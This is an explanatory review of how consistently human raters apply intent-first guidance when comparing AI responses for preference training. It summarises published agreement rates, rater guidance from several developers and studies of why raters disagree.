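# How consistently contract raters apply guidance to judge AI responses by intent rather than literal wording

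## What raters are asked to do when guidance puts intent first

Companies that build AI language models pay people to judge the models' answers. A worker reads a request and two or more responses to it, then picks the best response or ranks them, and the company uses those choices to train the model. Researchers call these workers labelers, annotators or crowdworkers, and "rater" here means any of them. The company usually supplies written guidance on what counts as better. Some of this guidance is intent-first, meaning that raters should reward the response that serves what the person meant, even where it departs from the literal wording of the request.

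Little is known about how consistently raters apply such guidance. No published study appears to have measured how often contract raters choose the literal response when instructed to go by intent, so most of the evidence comes from general agreement rates and from experiments with other people and other tasks. The guidance documents record developers' instructions but not how raters applied them.

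### A cover letter with the wrong company name

Suppose a user pastes in a cover letter and asks the AI to fix the spelling. The letter is for a job at one company, but one sentence names a different company, probably left over from an earlier application. Response A is the letter with its spelling corrected. Response B is the same corrected letter with a note pointing out the inconsistent company name.

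A literal rater checks only whether a response did what the instruction said. Both responses fixed the spelling, and the user never mentioned names, so this rater gives B no credit for its extra line, may see it as clutter, and narrowly prefers A. An intent-first rater asks what the user wanted the corrected letter for. Correct spelling does little to help an application that names the wrong employer, so this rater chooses B.

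A conflict item is a rating task in which the literal reading and the intended reading favor different responses. Many rating tasks are not conflict items. If one response answers a question correctly and the other gets it wrong, both readings favor the correct response, so it is impossible to tell from a rater's choice which reading the rater used.

### The raters and what becomes of their choices

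Rater pools vary widely in size and background. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. The contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a public dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions. They required a relevant degree for science questions and software engineering experience for code.

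Developers hire some raters directly and find others through freelance platforms or labeling firms. OpenAI used the freelance site Upwork and the labeling firm Scale AI for InstructGPT, while NVIDIA used Scale AI and a language company, Translated. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) describes a study that paid raters one cent per comparison on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. When a developer uses a labeling firm, its guidance reaches raters through that firm. Wang and colleagues noticed that Scale AI's raters gave strong preferences more often than Translated's did. They suspected that the firm might have trained its raters to do so, but thought easier prompts could also explain the difference.

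Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to rank four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine responses give 36 comparisons. The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, a network that assigns each response a score r. The difference between two scores gives the probability that a rater prefers A to B, which is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). They then used reinforcement learning to push the language model toward responses with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

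In this calculation, a consistent mistake does more damage than an inconsistent one. If raters chose A in three out of four cases like the cover letter, the best-fitting score gap would be ln 3, or about 1.1, in A's favor, and training would push the model toward leaving wrong names alone. If raters split evenly, the gap would be zero and training would not push the model either way. OpenAI would have had trouble spotting such a split because, to save money, most comparisons were each labeled by only one contractor.

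NVIDIA collected three to five ratings for each pair of responses, on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed most, discarded the pair if those three still differed by more than two points, and otherwise averaged and rounded them. They excluded pairs with a final score of zero from reward-model training. For example, if two raters slightly prefer the first response and one slightly prefers the second, the average is −1/3, which rounds to zero. The procedure removes careless ratings, but it can also remove pairs on which raters differ over how literally to take a request.

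### The InstructGPT instructions of 2022

InstructGPT is the best documented case of intent-first rating. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to do their best to infer the intent of the person who wrote each prompt, and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. OpenAI also published a long excerpt from the instructions for its final evaluations of the model.

In the excerpt, OpenAI asks raters to check that outputs are helpful, truthful and harmless. It defines a helpful output as one that follows the user's intention and helps the user solve the task. One example of helpful behavior is "Answering the question they meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it." Another is sensitivity to where the user might live, since "football" may not mean American football. If an instruction is too confusing, a good output asks for clarification and explains what is confusing. Raters tagged about 8 percent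 of the prompts in the comparison data as ambiguous.

OpenAI also limited how much an answer could infer. Raters were to mark down rambling answers and answers that assumed context the user had not supplied, unless the task implied it. For example, a polite reply to an email should not invent the excuse that the sender is busy this week, but a request for an email to Socrates implies that details will be made up. In most cases, raters were to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. They could reverse that order only if one output was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was not in a high-stakes domain such as medical or legal advice. For borderline cases, OpenAI suggested that raters ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

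Most of this guidance is a standard, which states an aim and leaves raters to judge how it applies, rather than a rule, which names the facts that decide a case. In the cover letter example, the aim of helping users solve their task favors B, and so does the customer-assistant question. The line about mis-asked questions fits less well, because the user wanted the spelling fixed and said so. B serves the further purpose of producing a usable application, and the excerpt has no example of a request that is correctly worded but narrower than the user's need.

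The excerpt is also an imperfect record of the guidance behind the training data. OpenAI revised its instructions during the project. It told raters to put helpfulness first while collecting training data, and put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness only for the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues also answered raters' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, so some of the guidance was never in the document.

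### Rater guidance since 2025

The fullest recent guidance comes from NVIDIA, where Wang and colleagues had raters score each of two responses on five scales before comparing them, and told raters to base the comparison mainly on overall helpfulness. The top helpfulness score goes to a response "completely aligned with the spirit of what the prompt was asking for" that also contains no unnecessary information. A response that misses the overall goal of the request in some way gets three out of five.

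Here the intent-first aim has much more detailed limits than in 2022, and several of them favor response A. Raters could tick a box to mark that a response should have addressed a mistake in the prompt, but only if the omission made the response confusing or misleading, and never if the response followed a natural interpretation of the prompt. Response A follows a natural interpretation of a request to fix spelling. A rater who considers the two responses tied must also slightly prefer the shorter one, which is A. However, under a separate line, raters should generally prefer a response that addresses a false premise or an ambiguity in a question. A rater could stretch that line to cover a slip in a pasted letter, which would support B, so two careful raters could use the same guidance and prefer different responses.

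The latest known version of Apple's guidance was leaked to the press. According to *Apple’s Preference Ranking Guidelines*, Search Engine Land obtained a confidential 170-page document dated January 27, with "Vendor" in its title, and Apple did not respond to a request for comment. Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence Raters Guidelines Leaked* (2025) reports that an earlier version, released in September 2024, was already available online and that the text had changed little since.

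Apple requires raters to identify implicit instructions as well as explicit ones. In Search Engine Land's examples, a question implies that the assistant should answer it, and "Another article please" carries over an earlier instruction to write for a five-year-old. Raters in these examples infer what the user asked for, not what else the user would have wanted to know. Apple also has raters score concision separately and penalize distractions from the main request, but give credit for useful extras in the overall satisfaction rating. B's added line could count as a distraction or a useful extra. For the final choice between two responses, Apple suggests that raters ask which one they would rather receive as the user, which is very close to OpenAI's 2022 question.

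OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, directs the model to consider underlying intent and context along with literal wording, and to ask for confirmation before a costly action if the user may have made a mistake. It also forbids the model to pursue goals in ways that the instructions neither state nor logically require. By this standard, B behaves well because it mentions the name and leaves the decision to the user, while a response that silently replaced the name would be harder to defend. These directions are written for the model, though. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the document as a shared framework for training and evaluation, but that doesn't establish that contract raters work from it.

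Some guidance requires raters to infer very little. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* defines helpfulness for its Mechanical Turk workers as how well an answer "directly and correctly addresses the user question", stays on topic and gives useful information. The workers then had to balance helpfulness against appropriate length, with a numerical weight for each. The definition doesn't cover what the user meant, so a worker could have chosen A without breaking any instruction.

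### Why response B could still be disputed

A rater who accepts the intent-first aim can still object to B. The second company might be a former employer, a client or the parent firm of the first, in which case the letter contains no error and B's warning is a false alarm. Or the user may have already noticed the name and want only the spelling done. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that raters did not write the prompts, so what a rater takes to be the intention may differ from what the user intended. It is also unclear how much B should point out. If it should mention the company name, perhaps it should also mention the dull opening sentence and the missing phone number, and at some point a user who asked for a spelling check will find the response tiresome.

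A rater who chooses A because of any of these objections has considered intent and reached a different conclusion. Counting every choice of A as a literal reading would therefore overstate how literally raters judge responses.

Researchers usually get around this with a gold item, a task whose answer they fix in advance and use to train or check raters. The cover letter would make a poor gold item as it stands, but a better one if the address, opening and closing all named one company and the stray sentence read "I have always wanted to work at [the other company]." The innocent explanations would then be much less plausible, and the researchers could fix B as the answer with some confidence.

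### Agreement, chance and the right answer

The simplest measure of consistency is percent agreement, the share of items on which two people choose the same answer. This is called inter-rater agreement when both people are raters, and rater–researcher agreement when one is a rater and the other is a researcher who set the task.

Percent agreement overstates how consistent raters are, because two people who chose between responses by flipping coins would still agree about half the time. Chance-corrected agreement adjusts for this. It equals (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected from guessing, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For example, if two raters agree on 80 of 100 pairs and each chooses the first response half the time, p is 0.8, c is 0.5, and the corrected figure is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6.

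For ratings on a scale, researchers often use a weighted measure of agreement that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Wang and colleagues used one, and so does *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of AI advice that loses sight of the user's goal. Two lay raters hired through Prolific, a platform for research participants, scored 191 responses for that benchmark after receiving worked examples and a comprehension check. Their averaged scores reached a weighted agreement of 0.82 to 0.90 with the authors' scores, depending on the scale. This suggests that lay people can apply a detailed rubric about goals much as its authors do, but two raters are a very small sample, and they scored single responses against a rubric rather than choosing between a literal and an intended reading.

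Raters can be consistent with one another without being correct about what the user meant, so none of these measures shows by itself that they have found the intended reading. Researchers usually have to use their own answer as the standard for correctness. Suppose a pool of raters judges 100 pairs, of which 10 are conflict items, and every rater takes every request literally but makes no other mistakes. The raters agree with each other on all 100 pairs. They agree with the researchers on 90, which gives a chance-corrected figure of 0.8 if chance agreement is again 0.5, and most people would call that good. But they disagree with the researchers on all 10 conflict items. Researchers can see this failure only by scoring the conflict items separately, and the figure of about 73 percent that Ouyang and colleagues report for agreement among InstructGPT's raters does not separate them.

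## How often raters agree with researchers and with each other

When contract raters choose the better of two AI responses, they typically make the same choice as a researcher, or as another rater, about 60 to 77 percent of the time. Random guessing would produce 50 percent agreement. Most published figures date from 2019 to 2023, when raters were comparing responses from much weaker models than today's.

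None of these figures measures agreement on the conflict items alone, and the raters' guidance varied between projects. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to infer what the user meant, but other projects asked raters to judge the quality of a summary or left them to decide what "helpful" meant.

### How far researchers agree among themselves

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives the most detailed figures. In this OpenAI project, raters compared two summaries of a Reddit post. The main criterion in their guidance was how well a summary represented the post, and another was whether it served the same purpose as the post. The researchers measured agreement only on which summary each person preferred, and excluded items where either person was indifferent.

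On comparisons between two summaries from the same model, raters agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. The standard errors are 2 and 4 points, so the difference could easily be chance. OpenAI had also trained these raters on items with researchers' answers and kept only those who agreed often enough. Stiennon and colleagues estimate that raters agreed with researchers 73 percent of the time across all the comparisons used to train the reward model.

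Agreement depended heavily on how difficult the comparison was. Raters' agreement with researchers ranged from about 65 percent, for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons, to about 85 percent, for the most proficient raters on the easiest. The hardest comparisons were between two summaries from a single model already trained with reinforcement learning, and the easiest were between a model's summary and a human-written one. Researchers' agreement with each other also varied with difficulty, from about 65 to 80 percent, but was about 95 percent where they discussed the comparisons. Discussion could therefore settle many of their disagreements, although people who have discussed a comparison are no longer judging it independently.

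Disagreement among researchers limits how well any rater can score against them. If two researchers choose different responses, a rater must disagree with at least one of them. To estimate the limit roughly, suppose every item has one best answer, which a researcher recognizes with probability a and a rater with probability b, and that anyone who doesn't recognize it guesses. Chance-corrected agreement is then a² between two researchers, b² between two raters, and ab between a rater and a researcher.

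With two options, 73 percent agreement is 0.46 after correction for chance, so a is about 0.68. A perfect rater, with b equal to 1, would therefore agree with a single researcher only 84 percent of the time, or 0.68 after correction. A rater as good as the researchers would agree with one 73 percent of the time. Even a perfect rater would fail a requirement of 90 percent agreement with one researcher's unaided answers on items like these.

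On the items that enough raters had judged, Stiennon and colleagues found that the majority choice of three raters agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a single rater. The simple model predicts a rise to 78 percent. Raters agreed with each other 72 percent of the time, which under the model means that a single rater would pick the best answer in about 83 percent of cases and a majority of three in about 92 percent. The close fit suggests that most disagreements were individual slips and close calls, which voting tends to cancel out. Voting can't correct a mistake that most raters make in the same way, such as reading a request too literally.

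### A shortcut that raters may have shared

Agreement was much lower in an earlier OpenAI paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). Raters from Scale AI picked the best of four texts, so guessing would match another person's choice 25 percent of the time. In one task they chose the most positive and happy continuation of a passage from a book, and in another the best summary of a Reddit post. To check the quality of the data, two of the paper's authors also answered 100 items that five raters had each answered.

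In the paper's appendix, an author and a rater agreed on the book passages 44 percent of the time, two raters 38 percent, and two authors 62 percent. On the summaries, an author and a rater agreed 38 percent of the time, two raters 46 percent, and two authors 61 percent. The main text gives 38 and 46 percent for agreement between authors and raters, but these match the appendix's figures for two raters and were probably copied from the wrong row.

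After correction for chance, agreement among researchers in the 2019 project was 0.49 on the book passages and 0.48 on the summaries, close to the 0.46 in the 2020 project. Agreement between raters and researchers rose from 0.25 on the passages and 0.17 on the summaries in 2019 to 0.54 in 2020. Most of the improvement therefore came from the raters, and OpenAI had worked much more closely with them in the second project. The comparison is rough, because the summaries came from different models and the second group of raters chose between two options instead of four.

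The 2019 figures also suggest that the raters judging summaries shared a criterion that the authors didn't. Under the simple model, an author and a rater should have agreed about 47 percent of the time on the book passages, and the observed 44 percent is within the margin of error. On the summaries they should have agreed about 52 percent of the time, but the observed figure was 38 percent, with a margin of 5 points. The raters agreed with each other too often for random error alone to explain their disagreement with the authors. If the main text's 46 percent is right rather than the appendix's figure, however, most of the gap disappears and the inference no longer holds.

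The behavior of the models trained on these ratings hints at the criterion raters used. The summarization models mostly copied, taking whole sentences from the source 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent for news articles. Raters preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones for 96 percent of the Reddit posts and 84 percent of the news articles.

The guidance asked for summaries that were useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on their own. It told raters to mark down information that wasn't in the text, but it didn't tell them to mark down copying. Ziegler and colleagues suspect, but did not observe, that some raters simply checked whether a summary was copied, because this is a quick way to make sure it is accurate. If so, those raters did something similar to reading the guidance literally, because they judged summaries by one easily checked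 condition rather than by their purpose.

There are good reasons to doubt parts of it. The researchers judged 26 of 30 copied Reddit summaries to be accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained on human-written summaries, so raters who preferred the copies to that model's work were often right. The result for news articles is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Stiennon and colleagues later found that their own raters preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its human-written summary, and generally agreed with the raters when they checked.

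The evidence that raters used a shortcut is stronger for Reddit posts. The 2019 raters preferred a post's first three sentences to the poster's own summary for 97 percent of posts, whereas simple copying did poorly with the 2020 raters. The later project used a filtered set of posts, which may explain some of the difference. The 97 percent came from majority votes among three raters, so if the raters were using a shortcut, voting would not have corrected the mistake and would have made it look more certain.

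### Agreement on general requests

InstructGPT is the most relevant case, because its raters judged responses to all kinds of requests under intent-first guidance. Ouyang and colleagues report that the raters who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5 percent of the time. To see whether the results held for other people, they hired a second group without a screening test, and those raters agreed 77.3 ± 1.3 percent of the time. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If the two groups judged different responses, the second group's may have been easier to judge.

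Both figures measure agreement among raters, not between raters and researchers. Ouyang and colleagues call them quite high and compare them with the 73 percent agreement among researchers in the summarization project. The tasks differed, so the similarity doesn't show that InstructGPT's raters were as good as researchers at judging what users meant.

The 72.6 percent agreement rate also wouldn't show whether raters were inconsistent about when to put intent first. Suppose one comparison in 20 was a conflict item, and raters split evenly on those but agreed 73 percent of the time on everything else. Overall agreement would fall by only about one point, less than the margin of error.

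To test whether different raters used similar criteria, Ouyang and colleagues also divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of raters in the training groups with 72.4 percent accuracy and those of raters in the group left out with 69.6 percent accuracy. The small drop suggests that the groups judged responses similarly, though they could have shared a habit of judging by literal wording.

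Agreement was lower at Anthropic, another AI developer. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that raters and researchers agreed about 63 percent of the time on which of two chat responses was better. Anthropic had not selected raters for agreement and mostly let them use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful, so the figure is closer to a baseline for raters with little guidance than to a test of how well raters follow guidance. It also rests on about 320 items, which gives a sampling error of nearly 3 points, and the researchers suspect those items were unrepresentative.

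The raters in this study had an unusual advantage because they wrote the requests themselves. A rater who asked for help with an email knew what the email was for, while a researcher reading the conversation later had to infer it. When they disagreed about what a request meant, the rater may well have been right, so it is hard to justify treating the researcher's answer as correct. It is unclear how much of the disagreement this advantage explains, since the data also included conversations in which raters tried to provoke harmful responses and then picked the more harmful one.

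Bai and colleagues also trained a model to predict the raters' choices, and the largest version agreed with researchers slightly more often than the raters did. Learning from many raters probably averaged out some of their individual errors, as majority votes did in the summarization project.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI assistants support people's ability to shape their own lives. Some of its tests resemble the cover letter with the wrong company name. In one group of tests, the user sends a paragraph containing a piece of misinformation without asking for anything, and a response scores best if it corrects the error. In another group, the assistant scores higher for asking a clarifying question when the request leaves out important information.

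The researchers had 468 Prolific workers score 900 responses, with about five workers per response. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and works for scores on a scale. Alpha was 0.320 between each worker and the average of the other workers. This is low, and agreement between two individual workers would probably be lower, because an average contains less random error than one person's score. OpenAI's o3 model, working from similar materials, had an alpha of 0.583 with the workers' average.

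Sturgeon and colleagues reviewed cases where the workers and the model disagreed, and tended to side with the model. They suggest that the workers may have lacked knowledge of the subject or spent too little time on each response. But the researchers had designed the scoring rubric, so they were not neutral judges of who had applied it properly. The result also combines six kinds of behavior, some of which have little to do with intent, and Prolific workers in a single study may differ from contract raters who do the job for months.

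The much higher agreement in *When Empathy Misses the Goal* came from averaging two trained raters' scores, so it does not show how much agreement one untrained rater would achieve.

### Audit results and independent ratings

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a Peking University dataset about the safety of AI responses, has the highest agreement with researchers. About 70 workers at a labeling firm first decided whether each response was safe, using 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the responses to each question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Researchers audited at least a tenth of the data in the batches that the firm had inspected. Over two months, agreement in these audits rose from 60–70 percent to 88–92 percent.

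The workers agreed with each other much less. In the larger of the dataset's two published versions, they agreed 81.7 percent of the time on whether a response was safe, 62.4 percent on which response was more helpful, and 60.9 percent on which was more harmless.

The audit results and the ranking results cannot both describe the same kind of judgment. If two raters each agree with a researcher on 90 percent of two-way choices, each differs from the researcher on 10 percent, so the raters can differ from each other on at most 20 percent and must agree on at least 80 percent. Agreement on helpfulness was about 62 percent, far below that minimum, while agreement on safety labels was 81.7 percent, just above it.

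Several explanations are possible. The audits may have mostly concerned the safety labels. The firm's own checkers reviewed each batch before the researchers saw it and may have corrected mistakes. A researcher who inspects a finished answer may also accept a choice they wouldn't have made themselves. Whatever the reason, the 88–92 percent does not mean that individual raters ranked responses for helpfulness as the researchers would have.

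The helpfulness ranking comes closest to judging responses by intent. Ji and colleagues told workers to set aside safety and correctness and ask whether the response gave the questioner what they wanted. Two workers agreed on this only 12 percentage points more often than they would have by guessing.

### The figures side by side

The table converts percentages to chance-corrected values on the assumption that every option is equally likely. With four options, chance agreement is 0.25, so 38 percent agreement becomes (0.38 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.17.

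| Study | Task | Options (chance) | Who was compared | Agreement | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Most positive continuation | 4 (25%) | Author and rater | 44% | 0.25 |
| | | | Two raters | 38% | 0.17 |
| | | | Two authors | 62% | 0.49 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Best summary of a Reddit post | 4 (25%) | Author and rater | 38% | 0.17 |
| | | | Two raters | 46% | 0.28 |
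| | | | Two authors | 61% | 0.48 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Better summary of a Reddit post | 2 (50%) | Rater and researcher | 77% | 0.54 |
| | | | Two researchers | 73% | 0.46 |
| | | | Two researchers, after discussion | about 95% | 0.90 |
| | | | Two raters | 72% | 0.44 |
| | | | Majority of three raters, and researcher | 77% | 0.54 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Better response to a general request | 2 (50%) | Two raters who produced training data | 72.6% | 0.45 |
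| | | | Two raters from the second group | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Bai and colleagues | Better (or more harmful) chat response | 2 (50%) | Rater and researcher | about 63% | 0.26 |
| Ji and colleagues | Safe or unsafe response | 2 (50%) | Two raters | 81.7% | 0.63 |
| | More helpful response | 2 (50%) | Two raters | 62.4% | 0.25 |
| | More harmless response | 2 (50%) | Two raters | 60.9% | 0.22 |
| | Audited batches | Unclear | Labeling firm's work and researcher | 60–70%, later 88–92% | Cannot be converted |
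| Sturgeon and colleagues | Score against a rubric | Scale | One rater and the average of the others | Not a percentage | 0.32 |

Assuming that both options are equally likely is reasonable when raters compare two responses, because their order is usually arbitrary. The assumption is less clearly right for labels such as "safe" and "unsafe," but using the actual proportions in BeaverTails, about 45 percent "safe" and 55 percent "unsafe," still gives 0.63.

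Chance agreement in the audits could be very high if they counted each of the 14 harm categories separately. If a category applies to one response in 20, two people who assigned it at random at that rate would agree about 90 percent of the time, because both would nearly always answer "no."

The tasks also differ in difficulty, and correcting for chance does not change that. Two of four summaries may be almost equally good, for example, and careful raters will split between them. The 0.32 from HumanAgencyBench is even harder to compare with the other values because it measures one person against an average.

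The older figures may not hold for current models. The 2019 raters compared texts from GPT-2, which often produced obvious errors. As models improve, both responses are more likely to be good, and the differences become harder to judge. In the summarization project, agreement was lowest when both summaries came from the same model trained with reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues likewise found that their model predicted raters' choices less accurately when it had given both responses high scores. But some developers now hire more qualified raters, which could raise agreement. NVIDIA, for example, required degrees for science questions. It is hard to say which effect is larger without new measurements on current models.

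### How often papers report agreement

Many researchers who use human ratings do not publish agreement figures. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined descriptions of 2,667 human annotation tasks in 1,603 papers published at major natural language processing conferences and journals between 2018 and 2025. The papers frequently reported how researchers recruited annotators and how much material the annotators labeled, but often left out agreement values, annotator training and how researchers settled disagreements. These omissions were especially common in studies that used people to evaluate models, the kind most relevant here. Reporting improved over the period but remained uneven.

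The figures in the table come from researchers who chose to publish them. Projects with poor agreement have less reason to publish, so typical agreement may be lower than the table's figures. Unflattering results are sometimes published, such as Anthropic's 63 percent, which its own researchers described as poor.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract the details from most of the papers, after testing it on 41 papers that people had coded by hand. These coders were professors, postdoctoral researchers and students, and they had definitions, examples, coding rules and practice sessions. Many of the questions they answered were factual, such as how many annotators a study had used. Even so, their agreement was only 0.585 on Krippendorff's alpha, so academics, like contract raters, find it hard to apply detailed written guidance in the same way.

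## What disagreement about intent consists of

An overall agreement rate is a poor measure of how a rater handles intent. Suppose a literal rater and an intent-first rater judge the same 1,000 comparisons, 100 of which are conflict items. Both match the researchers on 78 percent of the ordinary items, but on the conflict items the literal rater matches them 30 percent of the time and the intent-first rater 70 percent. Their overall agreement rates are about 73 and 77 percent.

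| | Ordinary items (900) | Conflict items (100) | All items (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal rater | 702 matches (78%) | 30 matches (30%) | 732 matches (73.2%) |
| Intent-first rater | 702 matches (78%) | 70 matches (70%) | 772 matches (77.2%) |

The literal rater usually chose the literal response and the intent-first rater usually didn't, but their totals are only four points apart.

Even a single rater's total score doesn't show how often they read literally. With the same mix of items, a rater who always reads literally and matches the researchers on 81 percent of the ordinary items would score 73 percent, and so would a rater who never reads literally and matches them on 70 percent of those items.

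In practice, researchers check only a sample of each rater's work. If they checked 200 comparisons per rater, the standard error on the gap between the two totals would be about four points, as large as the gap. The 20 or so conflict items in each sample would be more informative, because the expected gap on those items is 40 points and the standard error is about 15.

Majority voting can make total agreement even more misleading. If three literal raters vote and their mistakes are independent, the majority matches the researchers on about 88 percent of ordinary items but only 22 percent of conflict items. Total agreement rises from 73 to 81 percent even though agreement about intent falls.

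### Four reasons why raters differ

Scoring conflict items separately shows how often raters depart from the researchers' reading, but not why. A rater may have made a mistake. In the cover letter example, someone who skims the letter may miss that it names two companies, and would probably choose response B once a colleague pointed this out.

A request may also have several valid readings. A user who pastes in an essay and writes "Can you check this?" might want the grammar corrected or the facts verified, and the text alone doesn't show which. Raters can also agree about what the user wants but differ in taste. One may welcome a short note about the company name, while another finds any addition irritating. Other raters have no settled preference. They see little difference between the responses, pick one because the task requires an answer, and might choose differently on another day.

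Training raters and checking their work can reduce disagreement caused by errors, but neither can establish what a user meant by an ambiguous request like "check this." Researchers can give raters a rule for interpreting such requests, or tell them to favor a response that asks the user what they meant.

Literal reading is hard to classify. It is an error under intent-first guidance, but a rater may make it on every item where wording and intent conflict, so it looks like a stable preference in the data.

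### What divided raters in two large datasets

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of why raters disagree. The researchers obtained individual ratings for two datasets that had previously been released with only combined ratings. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, and four raters recruited through Prolific compared each pair. HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five raters from Scale AI scored each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers took the difference between a rater's two scores as that rater's preference.

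A pair counted as diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. 39 percent of the MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of the HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11 percent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other.

To find out why pairs diverged, the researchers examined 100 of them from each dataset and identified ten causes, which they grouped into four classes. Three of the researchers then independently labeled 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their chance-corrected agreement on the causes was just under 0.6. A pair could have more than one cause, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

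| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken output | 14% | 24% |

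A request counted as underspecified when the two responses addressed different but valid interpretations of it. In one example, a user asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response describes itself in the first person as a robust and scalable server, and the other displays a database prompt and waits for a command.

Underspecified requests account for about a fifth of diverging pairs, or 8 percent of all MultiPref pairs and 5 percent of all HelpSteer2 pairs. Because the samples are small, the true shares could be several points higher or lower.

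These figures don't estimate how common conflict items are, because both readings of an underspecified request are valid, while in a conflict item the guidance favors one. Other rows of the table may also include disagreements about intent. One user typed "!! Three x 9 minus s3v3n EQ-uals ??", and one response said the expression was impossible to evaluate while another offered an interpretation. Zhang and colleagues classified this as a disagreement about capabilities, though it could equally be about whether to look past the odd typing to the obvious sum. They might have classified the cover letter pair under length, because B is longer than A.

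Researchers in one study concluded that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than raters' errors, and that response complexity, length, underspecified requests and similar factors influence over 75 percent of them. The study only partly supports this. Its error class covers mistakes in the responses, such as false statements, which raters may miss or weigh differently, but the study has no category for raters who misread the request or rushed. The researchers identified causes by examining the pairs of responses. Even when two responses differ in length, the raters may have disagreed because one rater wasn't paying attention.

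### Asking the same person twice

Repeating a question can help distinguish a real preference from a guess. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how AI systems should use what they remember about a user, participants chose which of two responses they would prefer to receive. When they judged 75 of the comparisons again in a later session, they preferred the same response 68 percent of the time. The rate was 73.9 percent where they had originally called one response much better and 58.6 percent where they had called it only slightly better. The researchers used only the stronger preferences to test their models.

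If people always repeated a settled preference and otherwise picked one of the two responses at random, a repeat rate of 68 percent would mean that they had settled preferences on only 36 percent of comparisons. That figure is probably too low, because participants could also answer "about the same," and switching to that answer counted as a change. The sample is small, with a standard error of more than five points. Still, if people often don't repeat their own choices, some of the disagreement between two raters must come from the same instability.

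*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) tested whether the format of the question matters. The study used 720 items from Anthropic's dialogue data, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, each with two possible responses. The raters were 33 graduate students in a computer science course, not contract workers. In one format, the students scored each response from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better response, or neither, and said how much better it was. The same two students judged each item in both formats at different times.

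Two students made the same choice 59 percent of the time when comparing responses directly, and 54 percent of the time when the researchers derived their choices from the scores. A student's choices in the two formats matched 60 percent of the time, which is hardly more often than two students agreed within one format. Guessing would produce a match well under 50 percent of the time because "neither" was also an option.

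The formats also produced disagreement on different items. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if two students were at least three points apart. The overlap between the two formats' ambiguous items was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and chance would produce roughly 0.1 to 0.15. If the disagreements had come mainly from requests with two valid readings, and each student had kept to one reading, the same items should have divided the same students in both formats.

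The low overlap is partly due to how overlap is defined, since a harsh and a lenient student can score a response three points apart while agreeing on which response is better. The researchers also deliberately left "quality" undefined to encourage personal interpretations. Clear guidance to put intent first might have produced more stable answers, but the study didn't test that.

### A test for missing preferences

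Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many ratings do not express a preference. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains models on human ratings.) They draw on survey research from the 1960s onward, which found that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that the same person may answer differently a few months later. Psychologists have also found that people form preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

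The proposed test of a genuine preference is consistency. The person should give the same answer when the question is repeated, when it is reworded without changing its meaning, and when the options appear in a different order. The answer should also fit their answers to related questions. Inconsistent answers suggest that the person had no preference, constructed one on the spot, or misunderstood the task.

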